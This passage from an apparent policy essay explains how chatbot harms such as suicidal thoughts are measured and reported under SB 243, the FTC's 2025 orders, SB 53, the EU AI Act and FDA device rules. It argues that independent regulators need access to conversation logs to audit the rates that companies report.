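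SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it does not require an independent audit of the count. People injured by a violation can sue, and their lawyers could then demand the underlying records. This allows a company's count to be checked only after someone has been injured and has sued that company.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer the Commission, but the orders do not require them to publish their answers. The Commission may publish a report, but must protect trade secrets.

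Other laws require reports of serious incidents, but they do not fit this kind of harm well. California's SB 53 makes large developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defines these mainly in terms of catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so one user's suicide would not normally qualify. The EU AI Act has a wider definition, requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, including those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to health. But a provider that denies its chatbot contributed to a death may conclude that it has nothing to report.

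The rules for medical devices avoid some of this difficulty. American manufacturers must notify the FDA when information reasonably suggests that a device *may* have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA publishes these reports. The reports still don't show how many people used the device, and they include injuries and deaths it didn't cause, but officials can look for patterns across companies without waiting for proof in any one case. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that medicine also monitors approved drugs this way and that nothing comparable exists for chatbots' health advice. The device rules usually don't cover a general assistant whose maker claims no medical use.

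Outsiders can already check some of the companies' claims. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have published their safety labels so that others can repeat the analysis, and Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so another company could rate its own conversations the same way. But nobody outside Anthropic can draw a fresh sample of Claude conversations to check the rates, and paid volunteers can't replace a random sample of users. A regulator with access to the logs could take such a sample and have its own clinicians read it, including conversations the company's detector had marked harmless.
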